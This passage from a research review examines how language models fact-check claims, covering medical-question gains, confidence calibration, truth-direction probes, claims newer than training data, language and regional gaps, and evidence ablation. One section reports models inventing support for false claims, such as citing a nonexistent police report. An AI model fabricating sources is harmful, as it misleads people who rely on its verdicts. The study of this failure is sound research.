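|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | +2.4 points | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 80.8% | −1.4 points | 0.89 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | +11.2 points | 0.51 |

Documents helped most on the specialist questions, as the explanation predicts. Gains therefore varied more within medicine than one might expect them to vary between medicine and another subject, so an average for medicine would be misleading.

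The model's confidence was informative on the ordinary medical questions but not on the specialist ones. Some systems save time by searching for documents only when the model is unsure, but on MedXpertQA no confidence threshold did better than searching every time. Four other measures of uncertainty also failed, including agreement between repeated answers and the model's own rating of its certainty.

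Luck explains part of this. With ten options, a model that could answer about 5% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would get 14.8% right, and nearly two-thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses. No measure of confidence can distinguish lucky guesses from wrong ones, so even a score that perfectly separated guesses from the other answers would have an AUC of only about 0.68.

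Newer models knew much more, but their confidence on MedXpertQA was still a poor guide to which answers were correct. She and colleagues asked five of them to rate their confidence on 200 questions from MedQA and 200 from MedXpertQA. On MedXpertQA they answered between 31% and 58% correctly, so luck matters much less, but their AUCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 0.87 on MedQA to 0.61, and GLM-5.1 from 0.84 to 0.54. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 were already close to chance on MedQA, though they made only 8 and 18 mistakes, too few for a precise estimate. A developer who checked a model's confidence only on licensing questions could trust that confidence too much on specialist ones.

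**Label conventions.** ClimateFEVER includes a claim that carbon dioxide levels were higher in some pre-industrial eras, and labels it "not enough information". A model that knows the geology might choose "supported", because the claim is true as it stands, or "refuted", because it seems to imply that today's warming is natural. More knowledge of climate wouldn't help the model choose between these labels.

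Usmanova and colleagues had two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, review 40 verdicts that counted as errors across the four datasets. Both models judged the label wrong or open to dispute in 38% of these cases. The exact share is doubtful because the models agreed only moderately (kappa 0.55) and the team did not report checking them against human experts. The team still advises against reading much into differences of less than about five points on these datasets. Stating a dataset's conventions in the prompt, or merging overlapping labels, would show how much of a drop comes from those conventions or overlaps.

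**Wording cues.** The word-count classifier's lead over random labels roughly measures how well a dataset's wording predicts its labels. The lead was 6.5 macro-F1 points on SciFact, 13.7 on AVeriTeC, 15.0 on ClimateFEVER and 26.7 on ClimateCheck. The experts who wrote SciFact's negated claims deliberately avoided words that would reveal the label, which may explain the small lead there.

Some cues are legitimate. A post calling global warming a hoax is false in any dataset, so a classifier that learns this has learned something about climate. Other cues exist only because of how the test was built. In *Know2Guess*, a simple classifier based on words and letter sequences separated the unanswerable questions from the others with an AUC of 0.98, partly because words like "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were common in the invented questions. Qwen3-8B may therefore have been responding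 to the style of the questions when it abstained on every unanswerable one, although it also abstained on 36% of the answerable ones. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Training the classifier on one dataset and testing it on another about the same subject would distinguish the two kinds of cue. A classifier that learned real facts about climate from ClimateCheck should keep some of its advantage on ClimateFEVER, while one that learned only the habits of the dataset's authors should lose it. Usmanova and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so their results don't show which kind of cue was learned.

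### Whether one internal signal of truth serves all subjects

Researchers have also looked for signs of truth inside the model, before it chooses a label. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers whether a statement is true:

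P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of numbers after the model reads the statement, μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the result into a probability. The weights w are called a truth direction. If one direction worked for every subject, the model would have a general signal of truth that better prompts might use.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) review mixed evidence on whether truth directions carry over between subjects in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that they carried over between topics when the statements were simple facts. Bao and colleagues (2025) found that they carried over less well to broad collections of exam and trivia questions. Liu and colleagues had found that a probe trained on a single task generalised poorly, but that training on more than 40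 datasets helped.

Poulis and colleagues varied the type and difficulty of the task instead of the subject. Their factual statements are all about cities. Some are simple ("The city of Paris is in France"), some are negated or joined in pairs, and others require counting how many cities in a list belong to a country. They also used arithmetic with one, two or three operations. They tested four Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters, and the figures here are for Llama 3.1 8B.

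How well a probe carried over depended heavily on the layer. In some early layers, a probe trained on simple city statements was almost perfect on similar statements but got nearly every negated one wrong. It had apparently learned whether the city and country go together, which makes a plain statement true but a negated one false. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Testing only one layer could therefore lead researchers to find either a universal signal or none.

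In a later layer, truth directions carried over surprisingly well between easy tasks, even from arithmetic to geography. A probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on the simple, negated and paired city statements. A change in difficulty hurt transfer more than a change in subject. A probe trained on counting within lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, which suggests that the truth signal was still present but lay in a different direction.

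Asking the model to assess correctness also changed the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues gave the model each statement either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple city facts, the two resulting directions were almost at right angles, so they had almost nothing in common, but different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. Adding the question also helped some probes transfer. The probe trained on one-step sums became essentially perfect on the simpler city statements, and a probe trained on two-step sums, which had transferred poorly without the question, reached 0.96. The question didn't help probes transfer to the harder counting and arithmetic tasks.

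This comes closest to direct evidence that an instruction to judge truth changes how a model processes a claim, and not only how it words the reply. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own verdicts, so the clearer signal may not have made those verdicts more accurate. All their facts concern the locations of cities, so the effect of the same question on medical, legal or political claims is also unknown.

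## Claims newer than the training data, and less-covered languages and regions

Claims newer than a model's training data are a stricter test of transfer than claims about a new subject. A model may have read thousands of medical fact-checks in training even if its prompt contains no medical examples. But it can't have memorised a claim first made after its knowledge cutoff, or a fact-checker's ruling on that claim.

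A model can still do better than chance on new claims. It needs no recent news to give a low probability to a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts last week. It can also use the alarmed tone common in hoaxes, or match a claim to an old rumour that had different names in it. Some new claims are about old facts, as when a politician misstates last decade's export figures. A good score on new claims therefore doesn't prove that a model has information about recent events. Newer claims may also be harder in other ways, so missing news may not be the cause of a poor score.

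### The largest reported fall

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, had seven models judge about 6,000 claims as true, false or unknown. In the zero-shot prompt, they told each model to act as a fact-checking expert and explain its reasoning. They then compared results on claims from before 2024 with those on claims from 2025. The table includes the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for random guessing.

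| Model | Macro-F1 | MCC | "Unknown" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.9% → 64.4% | 0.47 → 0.29 | 6% → 9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% → 48.7% | 0.41 → −0.02 | 8% → 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.8% → 54.2% | 0.40 → 0.09 | 8% → 19% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 68.6% → 51.6% | 0.38 → 0.18 | 7% → 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9% → 45.4% | 0.36 → −0.07 | 8% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4% → 48.5% | 0.33 → 0.00 | 11% → 29% |
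| Qwen-Plus | 64.8% → 51.9% | 0.30 → 0.04 | 11% → 21% |

GPT-4o's score fell from 70.07% to 48.74%. Yang and colleagues call this score accuracy in their text but macro-F1 in their table. The fall in MCC is more striking, because it means GPT-4o's verdicts on the 2025 claims were no better than random. Every model's share of "Unknown" replies is a multiple of 0.25%, so the newer set probably has about 400 claims, which is enough to rule out chance as the explanation.

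The claims are newer than GPT-4o's training data. Papers give different cutoff dates for the model (October 2023, November 2023 or June 2024), perhaps because OpenAI has released several versions, but all are before 2025.

However, the two sets of claims don't seem to be equally hard. RealFactBench contains general knowledge, rumours and reports of events. On event claims of all dates, GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 49.0%, an MCC of zero and 32% "Unknown" replies, almost the same as its results on the 2025 claims. The other models also scored about the same on both. RealFactBench has about 1,560 event claims. If the newer set has only 400 claims, most event claims must predate 2025, so GPT-4o apparently did badly on older ones too. The newer claims may therefore be hard largely because they are about events, rather than because they are new.

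The older set may also be unusually easy. GPT-4o's macro-F1 on the whole benchmark was 64.5%, higher than on general knowledge (58.2%), rumours (56.3%) or events (49.0%) alone. This can happen if most of the general-knowledge claims are true and most of the rumours are false, because a model can then raise its overall score just by telling textbook facts from rumours. The general-knowledge claims come from datasets published before 2025, so the newer set probably has few of them. Pictures may also affect the scores, since about 42% of the claims came with one and GPT-4o scored only 50.9% on those claims when given just the text.

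Claude 3.7 Sonnet could judge some of the 2025 claims, with an MCC of 0.29. Yang and colleagues credit its strong results partly to its recent release. But more recent training data doesn't always help. DeepSeek-V3, which has a cutoff of July 2024 according to another paper, did about as badly as GPT-4o on the newer claims.

### Smaller falls, and one rise

Qazi and colleagues found a milder decline. They used the ten-step fact-checker prompt to test their models on 2,112 claims published after October 2023, half true and half false, and compared the results with those on 2,424 claims from before September 2021. Selective accuracy fell on the newer claims, but the team describes performance on the two sets as generally comparable. On the newer claims, the smaller models gave definite verdicts less often, which reduced their share of wrong verdicts, while the larger models gave more wrong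 verdicts.

Part of this decline could come from the mix of true and false claims. In the older set, 57% of the claims were false, compared with 50% in the newer one, so a model that always answered "false" would be 7 percentage points less accurate on the newer set.

*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 20,435 true and false claims from Chinese fact-checking sites, divided at each model's training cutoff. With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o judged 85.3% of the older claims correctly and 74.3% of the newer ones. Averaged over all models and prompts, accuracy was 6.9 points lower on the newer claims.

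*Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 596 Chinese news items from January to April 2025 (342 real, 254 fake). With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o judged 74.5% of them correctly. Accuracy was 83.9% when several copies of GPT-4o debated each item and others then judged the debate. GPT-4o's zero-shot accuracy was lower, at 67.1%, on an older set of posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, though social media posts are a different kind of material from news items.

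These two results agree closely. Han and colleagues' scores imply that GPT-4o labeled about 65% of the fake items and 18% of the real ones as fake, for a d' of 1.3. On CANDY, its d' was also about 1.3 for the newer items, compared with about 2.2 for the older ones, assuming that false items were as common in each group as in the whole dataset. Most of the difference between the two groups comes from true items, since GPT-4o labeled about 7% of the older ones and 25% of the newer ones as false. It seems to have treated some real events as false because it had no record of them.

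CANDY also includes a rough check on whether the newer items were harder in themselves. Forty-eight people with different levels of education took part in a separate test of 140 items, half from before November 2023 and half from after. People working without help did about as well on the newer items as on the older ones, so the newer items were probably not much harder. But people may have heard about the newer events on the news, which would have made those items easier for them. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same items fell from 78% to 71%, though a 7-point fall on 70 items could be chance.

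In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models 61,514 fact-checked claims and asked them to label each one true, false or no verdict. They found the opposite pattern, with GPT-4o more accurate on claims from after its cutoff than on earlier ones. The next table compares GPT-4o's results in the four studies that give figures.

| Study | Newer claims | GPT-4o, older → newer | Measure |
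|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 2025 | 70.1% → 48.7% | Macro-F1 |
| Guo and colleagues | After November 2023, to October 2024 | 85.3% → 74.3% | Accuracy |
| Han and colleagues | January to April 2025 | 74.5% on newer claims only | Accuracy |
| Saju and colleagues | After October 2023, to July 2024 | 72.6% → 80.5% | Accuracy of definite verdicts |

Abstention explains some of the disagreement. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of the claims in the study by Saju and colleagues, and their accuracy figure leaves those claims out. In a follow-up with claims from August 2024 to February 2025, they had GPT-4o pick out 1,970 that depended on events after its training cutoff. It gave verdicts on only 917 of these and got 83.5% of those verdicts right, which amounts to correct verdicts on 39% of the 1,970 claims.

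The rise may also reflect a change of source. The claims up to 2020 come from an existing dataset, and the later ones from a feed of published fact-checks. If false claims are more common in the feed, a model that leans towards "false" will appear more accurate on newer claims. The change of source is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because in a regression for GPT-3.5 that controlled for features such as the claim's label and language, the odds of a correct verdict still rose by about 10% with each later year.

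Saju and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained its models further after their stated cutoffs. That can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B also improved, from 63.3% to 68.6%, because the team ran a fixed copy of it. They also suggest that the models relied on style, or that some of the newer claims were about older events.

Differences in the type of claim are probably the main reason for the gap between RealFactBench and the Chinese studies. A third of CANDY's items are about health, where general knowledge can be enough to reject a miracle cure. Models were least accurate on CANDY's disaster claims, at 69%, compared with 79% on health. They were most accurate on culture, at 83%, but always answering "true" would have scored 79% there.

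### Keeping a test newer than the models

A claim published after a model's training cutoff may not be new to the model. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) tested six models on claims that fact-checkers published in the last quarter of 2025, after the models' cutoffs. It had each model write a fact-checking article about each claim, then compared that article with the published one on three measures. For some claims, all six models wrote articles that were suspiciously similar to the published ones on every measure. Four such claims concerned events, policies or other facts that were public before the cutoff.

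Han and colleagues checked for this problem by searching for earlier copies of their fake items, and found no word-for-word matches from before June 2024. That search would miss an old rumour that had been reworded, and they didn't check the real items.

Documents published after a claim can also leak the answer. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) found that a model did better on AVeriTeC when it could read such documents, which a fact-checker working at the time wouldn't have had. A fair test of new claims should therefore date the evidence as well as the claims. According to the same study, published in October 2026, no dataset yet did this for claims made after a model's cutoff. *LiveFact* (2026) comes close. It groups the evidence about each news event by date, so that a model can be tested on what was available at each stage, and it also measures how far the model relies on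 memorised knowledge.

Any fixed set of claims goes out of date as newer models appear. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which covers claims spread by organised influence campaigns, replaces its claims every week with new ones from a live monitoring system. Singh and colleagues can similarly rerun their program on each new archive of Community Notes. These updates keep the claims recent, but scores from different weeks are comparable only if the claims are about equally hard.

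### How models explain events they can't know about

Ideally, a model's response should indicate when the model lacks information about an event. Guo and colleagues found that responses mentioned the model's knowledge cutoff less than 30% of the time on average. Only Yi-large's did so consistently, in over 95% of cases. According to the study, these figures are for claims from before the cutoff, where the cutoff is less relevant, so they may understate how often responses mention it for newer claims. On 200 time-sensitive items per model, 75% of the explanations contained factual errors, such as the outdated claim that Joe Biden is the current president.

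The models often invented support for plausible false claims. For example, one false claim was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model replied that this was not a rumour and cited a police report and confirmation from the local government, but the police had found that no such case had occurred.

Annotators compared 22,000 explanations from 11 models with the evidence collected for each item. They found flaws in 4,891, and 91% of these came with a wrong verdict. About 35% of the flawed explanations contained fabricated support, and another 27% contradicted known facts. These two kinds of error made up a larger share of the flaws on claims from after the training cutoff.

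Rewording claims as questions seemed to help. The fabrication rate fell to 14% on claims that had previously led GPT-4o into error. The confident wording of the original claims may have made the model more likely to accept them. However, the team had chosen claims that the model had already gotten wrong, so a second attempt with the original wording might also have produced fewer fabrications.

GPT-4o was more cautious in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025). The team had GPT-4o and a Chinese model, GLM, write 92 news stories containing errors, including one about a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. They then split the stories into 1,337 claims for both models to check. The table shows how GPT-4o judged claims from its own stories.

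| GPT-4o's response | 165 true claims | 532 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 87% | 39% |
| Wrong verdict | 2% | 5% |
| No verdict | 11% | 56% |

GPT-4o rarely judged claims it had made up to be true, but it usually couldn't rule them out. That is often reasonable for claims about small, recent events. Search results reduced the share of claims without a verdict from 45% to 16%, but raised the share of wrong verdicts from 5% to 13%.

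GPT-4o failed to give a correct, properly explained verdict on 80% of the local-news claims it was tested on, compared with 39% of those from national or international news. Yao and colleagues think the gap arises because training data covers local events less. For example, a free rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, is mentioned far less often in training data than the opening of the Paris Olympics. The same reasoning applies to countries and languages that the training data covers thinly.

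### Differences between languages, topics and regions

The 61,514 claims that Saju and colleagues used are in 30 languages, though 38% are in English. The team analysed GPT-3.5's errors in most detail. When it gave a verdict, it was wrong on 50% of claims in Serbian, 46% in Arabic and 42% in Polish, but only 17% in German and 13% in Dutch. A lack of training text can't fully explain these differences, because Arabic and Polish are both widely used online. Fact-checkers in different countries also choose different kinds of claims, so the mix of true and false claims may vary by language.

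GPT-3.5's error rate also varied by topic. It was wrong on 37% of claims about the economy and environment and 22% of those about health. Its highest error rate, 68%, was on economic and environmental claims stated as facts in Serbian before 2019. That is worse than guessing, which suggests a bias towards the wrong answer as well as missing knowledge. One Serbian claim was that the country's agricultural exports in early 2011 were 40% higher than a year earlier. GPT-3.5 labelled this true claim false, and GPT-4o gave no verdict.

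The contrast in the study's title held for all five models.

| Model | Claims stated as facts | Claims expressed as opinions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 43.2% | 60.9% |

"Opinion" has an unusually broad meaning here, however. GPT-3.5 sorted the claims by how they were phrased, and it classed the German claim about HIV in the coronavirus as an opinion, although that claim is a false statement of fact and easy to reject. It classed the Serbian export figure as a fact. A person could check that figure only by looking up the statistics, and a model must have memorised them. The title's contrast may therefore be partly between claims that sound implausible and claims that depend on a specific figure. The team checked 50 of GPT-3.5's classifications by hand and agreed with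 48, but they used the same broad definition of opinion.

Qazi and colleagues found smaller differences between languages in accuracy, but large differences in coverage. Selective accuracy was up to 4.3% lower for Portuguese and Hindi claims than for English claims. The next table gives coverage across eight models and the three everyday prompts, calculated from the number of definite verdicts.

| Language | Claims | Coverage |
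|---|---|---|
| English | 1,769 | 67% |
| Portuguese | 734 | 58% |
| Spanish | 525 | 46% |
| Hindi | 399 | 30% |

Hindi claims were thus less than half as likely as English ones to get a definite answer. Machine translation of the replies may explain some of this gap, since it can make a firm answer sound vague.

The team also compared claims about the Global North (mainly North America, Europe and richer parts of Asia and Oceania) with claims about the Global South. They used 1,000 claims from each, with equal numbers of true and false ones, so a general tendency to judge claims false can't by itself explain a difference in accuracy. Selective accuracy was 6.2% to 12.1% lower on claims about the South for five models: Mixtral-8x7B, o1-preview and the three sizes of Llama-2. For GPT-4o it was 3.9% lower, which was not statistically significant. The study reports these as percentage decreases,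 so the gaps may be somewhat smaller in percentage points.

Coverage fell further than accuracy here as well. It was 22% to 28% lower on claims about the Global South for GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mixtral and the largest Llama-2, but only about 12% lower for the two smaller Llama-2 models and o1-preview. By declining to judge more of these claims, the larger models avoid some mistakes but give fact-checkers in poorer countries fewer usable answers.

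Region and language overlap in this comparison, because claims in Hindi are mostly about India and many in Portuguese are about Brazil. A model could fail on such a claim because it reads the language poorly or knows little about the place. Guo and colleagues found signs of missing cultural knowledge even in models built mainly for Chinese. On 100 questions about the traditional lunar calendar, such as how many days the second month had in a given year, accuracy was 19%.

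## What changes when the model is given evidence

When a model misjudges a claim, it may lack the facts or misuse facts it has. Giving it good evidence helps distinguish these cases. If the model fails on the claim alone but succeeds with the evidence, it probably didn't know the relevant facts or couldn't recall them. If it still fails, it has misread the evidence or applied the labels differently from the fact-checkers. A correct verdict is harder to interpret if the evidence already contained the verdict, or if the model would have given the same answer without the evidence.

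### Fifteen models on PolitiFact's claims

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models on 6,137 claims from PolitiFact's archive, which they had collected up to October 2024. Each prompt gave the claim and its originator, defined PolitiFact's six ratings, and allowed "Not enough information" as a seventh answer. Some models could also reason at length or search the web. In another test, a program searched 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles for the six most similar to the claim and added them to the prompt. The table gives macro-F1 for most of the models.

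| Model | Claim only | Web search | Six summaries, no web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
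| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | – | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |

Reasoning made little difference except in o1, which scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o. o3-mini scored only 0.01 higher, and the thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse than the standard version. Web search greatly improved the two GPT models' scores and slightly lowered the Gemini models' scores. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page, so they may have rarely used the search tool.

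The summaries raised macro-F1 by an average of 233%. That percentage is large partly because the starting scores were low. Llama 3.2 3B improved by 173% but scored only 0.38, while GPT-4o with web search improved by 21% and reached 0.92, the highest score in the study.

However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of claims, one of the six summaries was of the matching article, so a model mostly had to identify that summary and copy its rating. Deleting the rating might not have hidden the answer, because GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries with the verdict in its input and was instructed to focus on each article's main conclusion.

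This test shows that most of these models can match a claim to an existing fact-check, which is useful because the same rumours often return. The smallest Llama couldn't do this reliably, choosing the right rating for 41% of the claims although the answer was nearly always in its prompt. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by reasoning about it. The test can't separate the two, since copying a verdict takes very little reasoning.

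Much of the benefit of web search probably comes from finding an existing verdict, as may also be true for the Community Notes claims. When GPT-4o had web search but no summaries, it linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its replies. When Sahitaj and colleagues excluded well-known fact-checking sites from the search results, their best model gained only about 5 points on five labels. Their models were weaker and saw only short extracts from web pages, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

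### How much the six labels lower the scores

GPT-4o's macro-F1 of 0.26 measures how well it matched PolitiFact's exact ratings, so it doesn't mean that the model was wrong about the facts of three claims in four. GPT-4o chose the exact rating for 27% of the claims, less than the 31% that a program would get by always answering "False". But that program's macro-F1 would be only 0.08, so GPT-4o had some ability to tell the ratings apart.

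An early study shows the effect of the labels more directly, because it scored the same answers in two ways. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each rating. In one version, the models could write up to three rounds of Google queries and read ten results from each. The researchers removed PolitiFact's pages from the results. The next table averages the published accuracy figures over the six ratings. The two-label score counts an answer as correct if it falls in the same half of the scale as PolitiFact's rating.

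| Model | Two labels | Six labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, claim only | 64% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5, with search | 73% | 28% |
| GPT-4, claim only | 75% | 37% |
| GPT-4, with search | 78% | 34% |

GPT-4's accuracy falls by half when it has to choose the exact rating from six labels instead of choosing between two. Part of the drop is due to chance, since random guessing would score 50% with two labels and 17% with six. Sahitaj and colleagues found a similar drop with Llama 3.3 70B.

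With two labels, search made the models better at telling true claims from false ones and didn't only shift their bias toward one label. The d' score, which measures this ability, rose from about 0.8 to 1.3 for GPT-3.5, mostly because the model rejected fewer true claims, and from about 1.4 to 1.6 for GPT-4. But the percentages seem to exclude claims that a model called "uncertain", so search may also have changed which claims were counted. With six labels, search slightly lowered GPT-4's score, perhaps because choosing between neighbouring ratings is an editorial decision that facts alone don't settle.

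Checking only whether a model picks the exact label can hide useful information. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored claims from 0 to 1 for how misleading they were. Its average score was 0.37 for claims rated true, 0.55 for mostly true, 0.77 for mostly false and 0.90 for false. The averages followed the order of the ratings, even though the model would often have missed the exact rating.

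Even with the scale reduced to two labels, GPT-5.4 mini accepted only 52% of the true and mostly true claims at the chosen threshold, though it caught 92% of the false and mostly false ones. Its overall accuracy was about 89%, slightly below the 91% it would have scored by calling every claim false.

Models may still struggle to distinguish some ratings even when the prompt contains the verdict. GPT-4o with both web search and summaries identified 97% of the "Half true" claims but only 64% of those rated "Pants on Fire". The "Pants on Fire" claims it missed made up about 60% of its remaining errors, and it seems to have called most of them "False". The program found the matching summary less often for "Pants on Fire" claims, but those failures could explain at most about half of the errors.

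### Errors that remain when the evidence is complete

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran the diagnostic test more carefully by tracing evidence from the search to the verdict. They used 293 claims from FEVER, its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. A nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model judged each claim from up to eight passages. In the easy version of the test, a program searched a small collection of evidence that the datasets' annotators had selected.

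Accuracy was 81% on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC. The system made 62 errors on claims for which annotators had recorded evidence. In 56 of those errors, the model had been given all of that evidence, so more searching couldn't have added any of it.

In 33 of the 56, the final answer was "not enough information" although the label was supported or refuted. The model itself abstained on 15 of these claims, apparently because it applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. For example, it did not treat a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction as refuting the claim that the film was horror. It also did not reject stories that the evidence traced to satirical websites. These disagreements are about which inferences to allow, and an instruction specifying them might resolve some of the disagreements.

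The other 18 abstentions came from a program that checked the model's replies. One rule required an extra check when a claim reported what someone had said, and it treated "states" as a verb in a claim about revenue going to Nigerian states. On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. In five other cases, the model had reasoned that a claim was false but then output "supported". The program detected the contradiction but could only replace the verdict with an abstention.

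Larger models might not abstain less often. When ten models judged the same passages, they abstained on between 8% and 38% of the claims labelled supported or refuted, and the nine-billion-parameter Qwen abstained least. But nobody had checked whether the passages contained enough evidence to judge the claims, so some of the abstentions may have been reasonable.

Accuracy fell to 62% on FEVER, 57% on FEVER 2.0 and 36% on AVeriTeC when the program had to find the evidence itself, by searching all of Wikipedia or each AVeriTeC claim's full collection of web pages. The model received passages from every annotator-cited page for only six AVeriTeC claims. Letting the model plan further searches at least doubled the number of calls to it and recovered little of the lost accuracy.

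Giving a model more text does not always help. GPT-5 rejected more false health claims when given selected passages than when given the full study, but only with the short prompt. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) found that retrieved documents had mixed effects on biomedical verdicts and that fine-tuning was more reliable.

### Whether the verdict depends on the evidence

A model can judge a claim correctly without using the evidence it was given, because it may already know the answer. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They had a model judge a claim from a set of sentences and list the ones it had relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. All the claims were labelled "supported" or "refuted", and a model that relied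 only on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information" once the evidence was gone.

The next table, calculated from the published scores, gives the share of FEVER claims on which each model still gave the original correct verdict. In the last two columns, a lower figure means the model depended more on the evidence.

| Model | All sentences | After one removal | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
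| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL training | 96% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the persistent verdicts to knowledge from training. That is plausible for FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia. On the three other datasets, which cover science, climate and COVID-19, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell to about 2% or less after four removals. But Wikipedia articles often repeat facts, so the remaining sentences may still have supported some FEVER verdicts. A model may also have listed the wrong sentences, leaving the real evidence in place. The results after four removals are therefore better evidence of reliance on memory than those after one.

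The most striking case is the fine-tuned Llama, whose verdicts barely changed when the evidence was removed. But it may not have been relying on memory. Its training examples were all labelled supported or refuted, so it was never trained to answer "not enough information".

REAL, short for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, adds that practice. The model sees each training claim c twice, once with the full set of sentences S and once with the evidence removed. It learns by reducing

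loss = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | c, S) − log P("not enough information" | c, S without the evidence)

The first part rewards the right verdict when the evidence is present, and the second rewards abstaining when it is missing. Because annotators often record only some of the relevant sentences, the team had three other models look for more and added those chosen by majority vote.

REAL made the model's verdicts depend much more on the evidence, and this carried over to the other three datasets after training on FEVER alone. On climate claims, however, accuracy with all the evidence was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, at 75% compared with 84%. The tests left out claims originally labelled "not enough information", so they don't measure how well the model recognises evidence that is related to a claim but doesn't settle it.

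### Altered evidence, and evidence in other languages

Relying on evidence is a weakness when the evidence is wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested two small models on 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article from which GPT-4o mini had removed sentences that revealed the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles by deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, changing details in those similar sentences, or replacing sentences with unrelated ones. Each kind of damage affected 40% or 70% of the targeted sentences.

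With undamaged English evidence, Llama 3.1 8B was 80% accurate. Deleting 40% of the most relevant sentences lowered its accuracy to 56%, while changing the same share lowered it to 22% and changing 70% lowered it to 17%. In German, accuracy was 71% with undamaged evidence, 67% with 40% of the sentences replaced, 49% with 40% deleted at random, and 31% with 40% of the relevant sentences changed.

These falls aren't necessarily failures of reasoning. None of the claims had the label "supported", and Shah counted only the answer "Refuted" as correct. A model that abstained after losing the key evidence would therefore lose points, although Deng and colleagues would consider abstaining ideal. So would a model that followed key sentences altered to agree with the claim. Scores from a second set of models, which graded only how well each answer used the evidence provided, fell much less. Shah suggests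 that these graders underestimated the damage, but their scores may simply reflect sound reasoning from altered facts.

The language results have a similar limitation. Each percentage matches a whole number of claims out of 190, so the percentages seem to be the share of all claims in a language that the model called "Refuted". The German total includes 81 claims with other labels.

| Undamaged evidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
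|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 58% |
| German | 71% | 64% |
| Greek | 25% | 47% |
| Greek claims translated into English | 64% | 51% |
| Romanian | 18% | 34% |
| Romanian claims translated into English | 51% | 43% |

Giving Llama relevant evidence didn't make up for its weakness in Greek and Romanian. Machine translation helped, especially for Llama, which suggests that part of the problem was difficulty reading the language rather than a lack of local knowledge. But the test included no true claims, so it's hard to tell whether the models understood the translated text better or were just more likely to answer "Refuted".

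### Claims that nobody has documented

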